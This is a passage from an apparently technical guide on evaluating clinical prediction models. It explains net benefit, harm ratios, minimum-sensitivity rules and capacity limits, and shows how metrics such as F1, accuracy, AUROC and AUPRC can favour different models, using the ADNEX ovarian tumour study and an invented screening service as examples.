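The figure of nine applies to patients at the 10% threshold, where on average one patient in ten has the disease and nine do not. Patients with higher risks produce fewer false alarms per case, so the average over everyone flagged should be well below nine. This assumes the predicted risks are calibrated. If patients with a predicted risk of 10% actually have a 20% risk, the clinician is withholding treatment from people who should have it.

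In the invented service, a flag leads to a test, not directly to treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for this situation. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower one, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. The service's decision threshold corresponds to the lower one, where H is mainly the harm of the follow-up test and B is the benefit of earlier treatment for patients whose disease the test confirms.

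### Net benefit in 894 women

Surgeons can use ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, to choose between advanced surgery, which suits a cancer, and a more conservative operation. A common recommendation is to choose advanced surgery at a predicted risk of 10% or more. Among the 894 women whom Van Calster and colleagues studied, that threshold gave these counts:

| ADNEX at 10% | Malignant | Benign | Total |
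|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for advanced surgery | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Net benefit combines the cases found and the false alarms into one number, using the odds of the threshold as the price of a false alarm:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

The net benefit of ADNEX is 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9), or 0.443. The highest possible value is the prevalence, here 0.485, which a model would reach by finding every cancer without a false alarm. The obvious alternatives to using a model are to give every woman advanced surgery or to give it to none. Expected cost, in the last column, is a related measure that adds up the harm of the errors.

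| Strategy, with a harm ratio of 9 | Cancers missed | Needless advanced surgery | Net benefit | Expected cost per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced surgery for all | 0 | 460 | 0.428 | 0.51 |
| ADNEX at 10% | 20 | 164 | 0.443 | 0.38 |
| Advanced surgery for none | 434 | 0 | 0 | 4.37 |

The gain in net benefit over operating on everyone is only 0.014. Compared with that policy, ADNEX spared 296 women needless advanced surgery but missed 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine needless operations, the 20 misses offset 180 of the operations avoided, which leaves 116, or 13 per 100 women. Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing net benefit this way when the usual practice is to intervene in everyone. Using ADNEX is as good as avoiding 13 needless operations per 100 women without missing any cancer, even though it actually missed 20 cancers in total.

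The size of the gain also matters if the model is a burden to use. ADNEX must be used on about 69 women to gain one net case (1 divided by 0.0144). If a model needed an invasive measurement, 69 might be too many. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a clinician would put through a perfect test to find one case, then subtracting 1 divided by that number from the model's net benefit. If the number were 200, ADNEX would lose 0.005 and still have the higher net benefit.

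Vickers and colleagues say one should choose the strategy with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. A safety assessor will probably still want to know how certain the difference is. The 95% confidence interval for ADNEX's net benefit, 0.411 to 0.475, includes 0.428, the net benefit of operating on everyone. But this comparison is misleading because both figures come from the same women and rise and fall together with the number of cancers. A rough calculation of the paired difference from the counts gives an interval of about 0.004 to 0.025.

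Expected cost is the number of missed cases times the harm of each, plus the number of false alarms times the harm of each, divided by the number of patients. With harms of 9 and 1, ADNEX at 10% scores (9 × 20 + 164) / 894, or 0.38. When the threshold and the harms are fixed, expected cost and net benefit always rank strategies in the same order. However, analysts usually derive the threshold for net benefit from the harm ratio, whereas for expected cost they search for the threshold with the lowest cost in the data. In these women that was 6%, with a cost of 0.355. ADNEX underestimated their risk, so many women with predictions just under 10% had a true risk above 10%. Lowering the threshold partly made up for this poor calibration, but a threshold found this way may not suit another hospital.

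A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, so readers who disagree about the harm ratio can each find the net benefit at their own threshold. In an invented example from Vickers and colleagues, a model helps decide which men with a raised PSA (a blood marker for prostate cancer) should have a biopsy. Using the model has a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone or nobody, except at thresholds below 2 or 3%. Someone worried enough about missing a cancer to choose a threshold that low would do better to have a biopsy without using the model. The curve stops at 20% because Vickers and colleagues think it unreasonable to require a higher risk than that before accepting a biopsy.

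### Where a harm ratio comes from

Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds for ADNEX from 5% to 40%. A clinician using the 5% threshold accepts up to 19 false alarms per cancer found, compared with up to three for every two cancers at 40%. The weights can vary with the patient's characteristics and wishes, the health system and the individual clinician. Vickers and colleagues suggest that a doctor might choose a low biopsy threshold for a younger man with school-age children, and a higher one for an older man if the doctor doubts that early detection would help him.

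In this study, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both alternatives at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so the disagreement did not affect whether it was worth using. The disagreement does affect who gets which operation, because the threshold depends on the harm ratio. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is as bad as 19 false alarms should flag women at a threshold of 5% instead of using the flags in the table above, which are worse than operating on everyone at any ratio over 14.8 (296 divided by 20).

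When the ratio is calculated from outcome data, as in the drug example, others can check it. But Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* that such calculations include only quantifiable harms, such as deaths and costs, and that the results do not match what physicians do.

In their own method, panel members list every harm of acting needlessly and every harm of failing to act, and reword the list so that no harm appears twice. They rate and discuss the harms, then each divide 100 points among them. The threshold is the share of points given to the harms of needless action, since that share is H / (H + B). Jacobs and colleagues tried this with 95 postgraduate students, most of them doctors. Four groups considered when to treat tuberculosis as drug-resistant without a reliable test, and their final thresholds were all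 between 50% and 53%. Two groups considered when to move HIV patients to second-line drugs, and their thresholds were 24% and 42%.

The answer also depends on how researchers ask the question. Jacobs and colleagues showed some of the same students descriptions of individual patients with suspected resistant tuberculosis and asked whom they would treat. The students' choices implied a threshold of 36%. They apparently needed less proof when considering individual patients than after listing the harms. No patients took part in the pilot, and Jacobs and colleagues say that later research should involve patients.

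Researchers who study patients' preferences usually ask people to make a series of choices between hypothetical tests. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) analysed the choices of 72 patients and 50 healthcare professionals about bowel cancer screening by CT scan. The standard scan had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. The alternative had a sensitivity of 95%, which meant finding one more cancer per 5,000 people screened, but a lower specificity. The researchers lowered this specificity step by step to see when people would switch back to the standard scan.

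The median professional accepted 1,250 extra false alarms to find the one extra cancer, and the median patient accepted 4,250, the most on offer. Even after a reminder of the harms, 38% of patients and 6% of professionals refused to switch back at all. A false alarm meant a needless colonoscopy, and participants were told that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. The median patient therefore accepted eight or nine perforations to find one cancer. Patients may value finding cancer that highly, or many may have chosen the more sensitive test and paid little attention to the numbers.

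A larger study found that general practitioners (GPs) cared more about missed cancers than the public did. Buckell, Madyiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care*, surveyed 251 GPs and 1,005 members of the public in England about blood tests and similar tests that look for several cancers in people with symptoms. To make up for a fall in NPV from 99.9% to 96%, the public wanted a PPV 12.5 percentage points higher, while GPs wanted one 32.4 points higher.

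Part of the gap may come from the study design. The GPs saw both predictive values and traded one against the other. Each member of the public saw only one of the two, because the pair had proved confusing in a pilot, and the researchers combined the answers statistically. The public also read that a test with an NPV of 96% gets it wrong "rarely", which may have made the fall sound harmless. GPs, who decide whether to refer a patient, also have different reasons to fear a missed case than the radiographers, nurses and specialists in Boone's study do.

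Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 UK adults to choose between screening programmes. One more missed cancer put people off about as much as 11 more false alarms (9 to 15, given the rounding in the published results). That is several hundred times lower than the figure for Boone's patients. The most likely reason is that Dennison and colleagues listed cancer deaths separately, so a "missed cancer" mostly meant delay and false reassurance. Each death weighed more than 100 times as much as a false alarm. The figure of 11 is also an average across respondents, most of whom did not trade benefits against harms. About two-thirds belonged to a group that would probably choose screening even if it had only harms.

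A developer therefore can't take a harm ratio from the literature and apply it to a new product. The question used to elicit the ratio has to describe what follows a miss or a false alarm in the actual care pathway, including how many missed patients die and how many patients with false alarms are injured. Even then the result will be a range, and the developer should check whether the choice of model or threshold stays the same across that range.

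Someone also has to decide whose harms to include. In a third exercise by Jacobs and colleagues, about isolating people who might have COVID-19, much of the harm of a missed case fell on people the patient might infect. Some methods include the doctor's regret or fear of retaliation. These feelings help explain what doctors do, but a safety argument should leave them out, or healthy patients will undergo tests that mainly protect staff from blame. Clinicians may also overlook harms that patients feel. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) notes that physicians lean towards clinical benefit at the risk of psychological harm to the patient. Patients should therefore help set the ratio, and the developer should report both their answers and the clinicians' where the two differ.

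### The dispute over minimum sensitivity

Many developers skip the harm ratio and require a minimum sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues argue that such a minimum has no basis in decision analysis, though they concede that demanding 90% sensitivity to find 90% of cancers sounds reasonable. Their reason is that the threshold needed to reach the minimum depends on the prevalence and the specificity.

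The reason is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a model can gain one percentage point of sensitivity by giving up two points of specificity. The number of false alarms for each extra case found is then 2 × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence:

| Prevalence | Extra cases found per 10,000 patients | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra case | Threshold at which the trade is just worthwhile |
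|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 160 | 8 | 11% |
| 5% | 5 | 190 | 38 | 2.6% |
| 2% (invented service) | 2 | 196 | 98 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1 | 198 | 198 | 0.5% |

Two hospitals could require the same minimum sensitivity from the same model, but catching the last case needed to reach it could add 8 false alarms at one hospital and 198 at the other. If both think a missed case is as bad as 50 false alarms, the first should aim for a sensitivity above the minimum and the second should accept one below it. Each additional case caught also tends to add more false alarms as sensitivity approaches 100%, because the last few patients with the disease look most like healthy ones.

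In this invented example, the follow-up biopsy seriously injures one patient in 200. If there are 98 false alarms for each extra case found, about one person without the disease is seriously injured for every two extra cases found.

One argument for a minimum, such as the 98% derived from the hazard analysis, is that an assessor can test it by counting missed cases. An assessor can also calculate net benefit, but that figure does not show how many cases the model misses. ADNEX missed 20 cancers and raised 164 false alarms, and its net benefit would have been the same if it had missed 10 and raised 254.

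A minimum sensitivity also prevents many small gains from outweighing a few deaths. Suppose the invented service uses a harm ratio of 9. Its current model misses 40 patients a year and raises 1,960 false alarms, and a possible replacement misses 90 and raises 1,400. The replacement's 50 extra misses count as 450 false alarms, but it raises 560 fewer, so it has the higher net benefit. A minimum sensitivity of 90% would rule it out, because its sensitivity is 77.5%. If the disease is often fatal when missed, most people would probably welcome the minimum.

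A decision analyst would answer that anyone who objects to this swap does not accept a ratio of 9. At any ratio above 11.2, the old model has the higher net benefit. That is correct, but using it to choose a model requires knowing the ratio fairly precisely, and the studies above suggest that nobody does. A minimum protects patients if the team sets the ratio too low. Some people may also reject the swap at any ratio, because they think sparing many people a minor harm does not justify letting a few die. Net benefit adds up harms across patients, so it cannot account for that view.

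Net benefit also depends on how common the disease is in the test data. Flores and colleagues criticise it for assuming that patients in practice will resemble those in the data, and they propose a score that averages performance over a plausible range of prevalences. Still, the harm ratio used in net benefit can stay the same when the disease becomes rarer, while the ratio implied by a fixed sensitivity changes.

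The two approaches work together if the team treats the minimum sensitivity as a constraint and checks the false alarms it adds. The team derives the minimum from a hazard at a stated prevalence, discards the models and thresholds that fail it, and picks the one with the highest net benefit from the rest. It then works out how many extra false alarms come with each of the last cases needed to reach the minimum, and compares that number with the range of harm ratios from its panel or preference study. Suppose the range for the invented service is 50 to 150. If raising sensitivity from 97% to 98% lowers specificity by two points, each extra case found brings 98 extra false alarms, and there is no conflict. If specificity falls by five points, the number is 245, and the hospital has to change the model or the pathway, or explain openly why it accepts more false alarms per case than its own panel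 thought right. The hospital should repeat the check whenever the prevalence changes.

Rahimi, Wiens and colleagues (2026), in *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children*, used a one-minute recording from a fingertip-style oxygen sensor to predict which children with a suspected or confirmed infection would die. They set the threshold to reach a sensitivity of at least 80% and also published decision curves. Mortality was 7% in children under six months and 4.1% in older children. If raising sensitivity by one point lowered specificity equally in both groups, each extra death predicted would come with about 1.8 times as many extra false alarms in the older group. A common minimum of 80% therefore implies a different ratio between the harm of a missed death and the harm of a false alarm in each group.

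### When the hospital cannot see everyone it flags

The example so far assumes that every flagged patient gets the follow-up test. Suppose the invented hospital can do only 1,400 of these tests a year, while its model flags 2,320 patients. If staff test patients in the order they arrive, they will test 60% of those flagged and find about 217 of the 400 cases. The model's sensitivity is still 90%, but only 54% of the patients with the disease get the test, and the net benefit falls by two-fifths.

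*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives formulae for the realised net benefit, which is the net benefit that remains when capacity is limited. One of its case studies is a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care when only three beds are available. A hospital that compares models on ordinary net benefit may pay for an improvement that it has no capacity to use.

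Testing the patients with the highest predicted risks first would recover some of the loss. The model's ranking then matters more, particularly at the top. Capacity also varies by day, which yearly totals don't show. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation, tested on emergency department data from a Los Angeles hospital, in which a healthcare provider can take on only the two highest-risk patients each day. Under this rule, the third patient on a busy day may go unseen even if their risk is higher than that of anyone seen the day before.

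Scarcity also changes the harm ratio, because a false alarm can take a test appointment from a patient who has the disease. Each false alarm then does more harm, so the threshold should rise. The hospital should still work out the threshold it would use if capacity were unlimited. Patients above that threshold who go untested would benefit from more appointments, and their number is the best argument for funding more. If appointments remain after everyone above that threshold has been tested, the hospital should leave them empty, because the test's expected harm to the remaining patients is greater than its benefit.

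## Why metrics that look alike favour different models

A team that has not agreed on a harm ratio still has to choose between models, and it will usually compare them on a familiar metric such as sensitivity, accuracy, F1 or AUROC. Because real models make mistakes, the choice of metric can decide which model ranks highest. These metrics can look like different ways of measuring the same thing because a perfect model would get the top score on all of them.

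### When two metrics are interchangeable

Two metrics are interchangeable for choosing a model only if they rank the candidates in the same order, regardless of how high the scores are. *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) measures the distance between two metrics as the share of model pairs that they rank in opposite orders. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if one is the reverse of the other.

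Some metrics always rank models in the same order. The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the Youden index is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The Jaccard index divides the true positives by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives. It always ranks models in the same order as F1, so a paper that reports both gives the same ranking twice.

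Other metrics agree only under certain conditions. PPV depends on specificity in this way:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If sensitivity and prevalence are fixed, PPV rises whenever specificity does, so the two metrics rank models identically. Suppose several models each find 360 of the 400 cases in the invented service and differ only in their false alarms. The model with the fewest false alarms has the best specificity, PPV, NPV, accuracy, F1 and net benefit. A team can therefore avoid much of the argument over metrics by setting every candidate's threshold to the same sensitivity and then counting false alarms.

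This works only if the team tests all the models on the same patients. A model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% has a PPV of 27% in the invented service. A worse model, with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 90%, would have a PPV of 69% at a clinic where a fifth of the patients have the disease.

Metrics also rank models the same way when the number of flagged patients is fixed. If the hospital tests exactly the 1,400 patients with the highest predicted risks, PPV is the number of cases found divided by 1,400, and sensitivity is the number of cases found divided by the 400 cases in total. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that net benefit also gives this ranking.

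### Two models for the invented service

Candidate models usually differ in both kinds of error. Suppose the invented service can choose between two models. Model A has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, so each year it misses 20 patients and raises 3,920 false alarms. Model B has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, so each year it misses 80 patients and raises 588 false alarms. Neither reaches the minimum sensitivity of 98% derived earlier, but the team may still have to decide which to develop further.

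| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better score | Extra false alarms allowed per extra case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% | A | Any number |
| NPV | 99.87% | 99.58% | A | 238 |
| Youden index | 0.75 | 0.77 | B | 49 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.26 | 0.52 | B | 5 |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.49 | B | 3 |
| PPV | 8.8% | 35.2% | B | 1.8 |
| Accuracy | 80.3% | 96.7% | B | 1 |
| Specificity | 80% | 97% | B | None |

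The last column shows, for each metric, how many extra false alarms A could raise per extra case it finds before its score fell below B's. A finds 60 more cases than B and raises 3,332 more false alarms, or about 56 for each extra case. It therefore scores higher than B on the metrics where the limit is above 56 and lower on the rest.

A is better only if one missed case outweighs about 56 false alarms. If the hospital's panel had judged a missed case to be as bad as 50 to 150 false alarms, as supposed earlier, A would be better over nearly all of that range. If the follow-up test is the biopsy that seriously injures one patient in 200, choosing A means finding 60 more patients with the disease and seriously injuring about 17 more people who don't have it. Someone has to decide whether that is worthwhile, and a team that picks the model with the higher F1 has decided, perhaps without noticing,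 that it is not.

Each metric's arithmetic sets its exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms. Accuracy counts every error once, so its rate is one to one. A missed case lowers the Youden index by 1/400, through sensitivity, and a false alarm lowers it by 1/19,600, through specificity, so a miss counts 49 times as much. That number is the odds against having the disease, so at a prevalence of 20% it would be 4, even though a missed diagnosis would harm the patient just as much. Van Calster and colleagues object to the Youden index because choosing the threshold that maximises it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, and implies that the best threshold is the prevalence.

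Piérard and colleagues show that many metrics are versions of a single formula:

score = (a × TN + d × TP) / (a × TN + b × FP + c × FN + d × TP)

TN, FP, FN and TP are the numbers of true negatives, false positives, false negatives and true positives, and a, b, c and d are their weights. Accuracy gives all four a weight of 1. Sensitivity gives a weight of 0 to everyone without the disease. F1 gives a weight of 0 to true negatives, 1 to true positives, and 0.5 to false positives and false negatives.

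A missed case counts as worse than a false alarm under F1, even though the formula gives the two errors equal weight, because a missed case also removes a true positive from the numerator. How much worse depends on the comparison model. One missed case counts as much as about three false alarms when the comparison is with B, and about 11 when it is with a model whose F1 is as low as A's. A team that uses F1 therefore has no fixed harm ratio to defend.

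F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, and it is popular partly because it seems to balance them. Piérard and colleagues point out that an average of two metrics need not rank models in an order between the rankings those metrics give, and that F1 sometimes ranks models exactly as PPV or sensitivity alone would. As with the stop-sign detector's combined score, PPV and sensitivity are easier to check separately.

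The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the flags and the true outcomes, uses all four counts but does not solve the problem either. In the invented service it allows only about five false alarms per extra case, although Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* that researchers often consider it particularly informative when one outcome is rare. *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* (2024) rejects it for ranking models, even at a fixed prevalence, because it breaks the paper's axioms for performance rankings.

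### Models with the same AUROC

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so two models with the same AUROC can make very different errors at the threshold a hospital uses.

Suppose model C has an ROC curve made of two straight lines that meet at a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. Model D's curve has the same form, but its lines meet at a sensitivity of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Both models have an AUROC of 0.85. The curves cross at a sensitivity of about 79%. D is better below that point, and C is better above it.

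| What the invented service needs | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| To find 380 of the 400 cases | 4,900 false alarms | 15,876 false alarms |
| To raise no more than 980 false alarms | 76 cases found | 300 cases found |

A hospital that must find nearly every case would want model C, and one with few follow-up appointments would want model D. The models' AUROCs cannot help either hospital choose. Even if D's AUROC were slightly higher, say 0.86, the hospital that must find nearly every case should still want C.

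Flores and colleagues found something similar in real data on breast cancer risk. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers compared two logistic regressions with two models built by XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They tuned one of the XGBoost models to focus on a threshold of 2%. Its AUROC was 0.591, below the regressions' 0.601 and 0.606, and its predictions were the worst of the four when judged over all thresholds. Between 1.66% and 3%, however, the average loss from its errors was about a fifth lower than any other model's, so choosing by AUROC would have meant choosing a worse model for this decision.

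AUROC also weighs one kind of error against another, though less visibly. Flores and colleagues explain a 2009 result by the statistician David Hand. For a calibrated model, AUROC amounts to averaging the harm from errors over many thresholds, with the most weight on those where the model's predictions are most common. Each threshold corresponds to a harm ratio, so comparing two models by AUROC may mean judging each by a different mix of harm ratios.

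They recommend choosing the metric by the kind of decision. Net benefit fits when staff can act on each patient independently and the threshold is known. If the threshold is uncertain, they suggest averaging the harm from errors over the plausible range, as they did for tamoxifen. AUROC fits when staff can act on only a limited number of patients and nobody yet knows how many. By this reasoning, AUROC is a reasonable way to compare models before anyone knows how a hospital will use them, but a team that already has a harm ratio or a minimum sensitivity can choose a better metric.

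### How 32 measures fare

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures against two criteria that help to explain why familiar metrics can favour the wrong model. The first is whether a measure is strictly proper, semi-proper or improper. With a strictly proper measure, such as log loss, only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score. With a semi-proper measure, such as AUROC, incorrect probabilities can match that score, and with an improper measure they can score better than the correct ones. A measure fails the second criterion if it mixes statistical performance with the harms of errors without weighing those harms properly.

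| What the measures assess | Number assessed | Number meeting both criteria | Measures that fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of patients | 3 | 1 | AUPRC, partial AUROC |
| Calibration | 6 | 6 | None |
| Overall closeness of predictions to outcomes | 9 | 7 | Discrimination slope, mean absolute prediction error |
| Classification at a threshold | 11 | 0 | All, including accuracy, F1, sensitivity and PPV |
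| Clinical utility | 3 | 3 | None |

Seventeen measures met both criteria, F1 met neither, and the rest met one. All 11 classification measures are improper at most of the thresholds a clinic would use, because a threshold implies a harm ratio and these measures don't include it.

Accuracy can favour a model whose predictions are wrong. Suppose one missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, so models flag patients whose predicted risk is at least 10%. Suppose also that 100 patients each have a true risk of 20%. A model that correctly predicts 20% flags all of them, finding 20 cases and raising 80 false alarms. A model that wrongly predicts 5% flags none and misses the 20 cases. The first model's accuracy is 20% and the second's is 80%. But missing 20 cases is as bad as raising 180 false alarms, so the first model does much more good.

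This happened with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model whose predicted risks were too low. Van Calster and colleagues corrected them with logistic recalibration, which fits a simple regression of the outcome on the model's original predictions. Recalibration cannot change how patients are ranked by risk, so AUROC stayed at 0.91. At the 10% threshold, the other results changed as follows, with error counts calculated from the published rates.

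| ADNEX at 10%, in 894 women | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 20 | 7 |
| False alarms | 164 | 269 |
| Sensitivity | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Specificity | 64.3% | 41.5% |
| Accuracy | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Youden index | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

After the correction, the model flagged 13 more women with cancer and raised 105 more false alarms, or about eight for each extra cancer found. A 10% threshold allows nine false alarms per cancer found, so the corrected model is slightly better, and its net benefit is slightly higher. Accuracy, F1 and the Youden index all fall sharply, so a team that used any of them to decide whether to keep the correction would have rejected it and left those 13 women unflagged.

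The gain in net benefit is tiny, so the ADNEX result is not strong evidence that recalibration helps patients. The researchers also fitted and tested the correction on the same 894 women, which makes the corrected risks look more accurate than they would be at a new hospital. But the result shows that accuracy and F1 can fall substantially even when a model's probabilities improve and its clinical value does not fall.

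Sensitivity is improper too, because a model that flags everyone scores 100%. This is a reason not to rank models by sensitivity alone, but developers can still use it to count missed cases. Van Calster and colleagues accept sensitivity as a descriptive measure if developers report specificity beside it. Developers can also set a minimum sensitivity based on a hazard and use a different measure to rank the models that meet it.

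### The dispute over the precision-recall area

Many researchers prefer AUPRC to AUROC when a disease is rare because healthy people then far outnumber sick ones. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) points out that even a small false-alarm rate can then produce many false positives among the detections. Suppose a new model for the invented service keeps a sensitivity of 80% but cuts the false-alarm rate from 3% to 1%. False alarms fall from 588 to 196 and PPV rises from 35% to 62%. If nothing changes at higher sensitivities, AUROC rises by less than 0.03, so a reader could easily overlook a big improvement for patients and staff.

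*VAE-Inf* (2026) makes the same argument, relying on a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports average precision, a common way of calculating AUPRC, alongside AUROC. It explains that a model with a high AUROC can still have low precision among the patients it ranks highest.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reply that a metric used for model selection should rank the better model first, and that how high or low its values look is irrelevant to this. AUROC and AUPRC can rank two models differently only if the models' curves cross. If one model has a higher specificity than the other at every sensitivity, it also has a higher PPV at every sensitivity, so both metrics rank it first, however rare the disease.

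Models C and D have equal AUROCs, but in the invented service C has an AUPRC of 0.07 and D has an AUPRC of 0.19. If a hospital that needs a sensitivity of 95% chose by AUPRC, it would get D, with 15,876 false alarms, instead of C, with 4,900.

McDermott and colleagues prove why AUPRC leans this way. If the threshold is set in turn at the score of each patient with the disease, the two areas are:

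AUROC = 1 − average of (false-alarm rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false-alarm rate / share of all patients flagged)

Near the top of the ranking, the model has flagged very few patients, so dividing by the share flagged gives each false alarm there a large weight. The researchers then consider correcting a single mistake, in which a healthy patient is ranked just above one with the disease. Swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more when they are nearer the top.

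Swapping two patients at the top of a ranking can raise AUPRC more than 100,000 times as much as a swap lower down. Suppose the invented service ranks a healthy patient first and a patient with the disease second. Swapping them raises the precision at the second patient's position from 1/2 to 1. Now suppose the patient with the disease is in position 10,001, just below a healthy patient, and is the 390th case from the top. Swapping these two raises precision only from 390/10,001 to 390/10,000, although the patient in position 10,001 is in far more danger of being missed.

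For this reason McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when missed cases are especially harmful, as in early screening for cancer. *BiPETE* (2025), which introduces a model that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from health records, instead recommends AUPRC for rare conditions where misses are harmful, because it reflects missed cases through recall. I think McDermott and colleagues have the better argument, because AUROC also includes recall, and the proof shows that AUPRC gives less weight to the low-scoring patients whom a model is likely to miss. AUROC is only a partial remedy, though, since it gives those patients the same weight as everyone else, and a service especially concerned about missed cases should give them more.

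#### Effects on subgroups

AUPRC may also favour some groups of patients over others. If a model serves two groups and the disease is much rarer in one, most patients in that group have low scores, and improvements among low scores hardly affect AUPRC. McDermott and colleagues prove that, as the disease's prevalence in one group approaches zero, the single correction that would raise AUPRC most will almost certainly involve two patients from the other group. The proof assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated in the group where the disease is rarer, which is true of few real models.

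They first tested the idea on simulated data, with a prevalence of 5% in one group and 1% in the other. When they repeatedly changed the scores to raise AUROC, both groups benefited about equally. When they did the same to raise AUPRC, the higher-prevalence group benefited more, and in the more realistic version of the experiment the ranking in the other group got worse. That version had only 100 people in each group, so the lower-prevalence group had about one case, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a real hospital.

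They then trained XGBoost models on four public datasets, one of which contains hospital records, and compared groups by sex and race. Results were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalence. Where prevalence differed more, selecting models by AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group slightly more than selecting by AUROC did. The prevalence ratios were all well below the five-to-one ratio in the simulation. These results justify checking each group's sensitivity when a team has used AUPRC to choose a model, but they do not establish how much harm AUPRC has done in medicine.

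#### When the precision-recall area is useful

McDermott and colleagues accept AUPRC when false alarms matter much more than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern. Their example is choosing a few promising molecules for expensive laboratory tests. A hospital with very few follow-up appointments is similar in one respect, because only the top of the ranking affects who gets one. McDermott and colleagues still recommend AUROC there if the hospital must share the benefit fairly between groups. But AUROC does not ensure fairness either, and a hospital that knows how many patients it can follow up can count how many cases each model finds in each group among that number of top-ranked patients.

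Van Calster and colleagues advise against AUPRC for models that support clinical decisions, partly because it ignores true negatives. They also argue that a disease's rarity does not show which errors matter more, because the harm of an error depends on the decision, not on how common the disease is in the population. They make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in a scan, where true negatives cannot be counted.

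Some of the disagreement has spread because papers repeat a claim without adequate citations. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, with help from a language model, and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better than AUROC when one outcome is rare. Of these, 167 cited no support and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The paper they cited most often argues that the precision-recall curve can be more informative, but not that the area under it is a better metric. This distinction matters because a clinician can use the curve to look up the PPV at the sensitivity the clinic needs, while the area averages over sensitivities the clinic would never use.

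### What researchers report

Reviews of published studies show that a few metrics dominate. Flores and colleagues had a language model classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At the two general conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classification used accuracy. At the health conference, AUROC was the most common metric. Log loss and other proper scoring rules, which assess predicted probabilities, were rare at all three, although developers routinely train models with log loss.

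Medical reviews find the same preference for AUROC and accuracy, but most studies report something else as well:

| Review | Studies | Most common metric | Studies with more than one metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare events in health records | 117 | AUROC; 25 studies used it alone | 74% |
| Outcomes predicted from patients' own reports | 94 | AUROC, 64% | 88% |
| Outcomes of children in hospital | 26 | AUROC, 88% | 85% |

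The review of rare events is the most informative about why researchers chose their metrics. Gebeyehu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of rare medical events in electronic health records using machine learning*, found that 31 of the 117 studies reported a single metric: AUROC in 25, sensitivity in three, AUPRC in two and F1 in one. Only three studies (four by another count in the review) took account of the different consequences of false positives and false negatives. In half of the studies, the event affected fewer than 8% of patients, so the metrics in the table for models A and B could easily have favoured different models.

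The other two reviews in the table are *Using artificial intelligence to predict patient outcomes from patient-reported outcome measures* and *Machine learning for predicting clinical outcomes of hospitalised children*. In the first, 46% of papers reported accuracy, and only three papers explicitly described how clinicians had helped develop the model. Clinicians may have helped with others without being mentioned, but papers that omit their role are unlikely to explain what a missed case would mean to clinicians.

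Accuracy is more common in imaging. In *Publicly Available Datasets for Artificial Intelligence in Neurosurgery*, Chan, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 86 studies and found that accuracy was the metric reported most often. It was used in 48% of the studies on segmentation, in which a model outlines a structure in a scan. Yet a model that outlines nothing can score well on accuracy, as can a rule that flags nobody. The Dice score, which is F1 calculated over the pixels or voxels of an image, suits segmentation much better, but only 60% of those studies used it.

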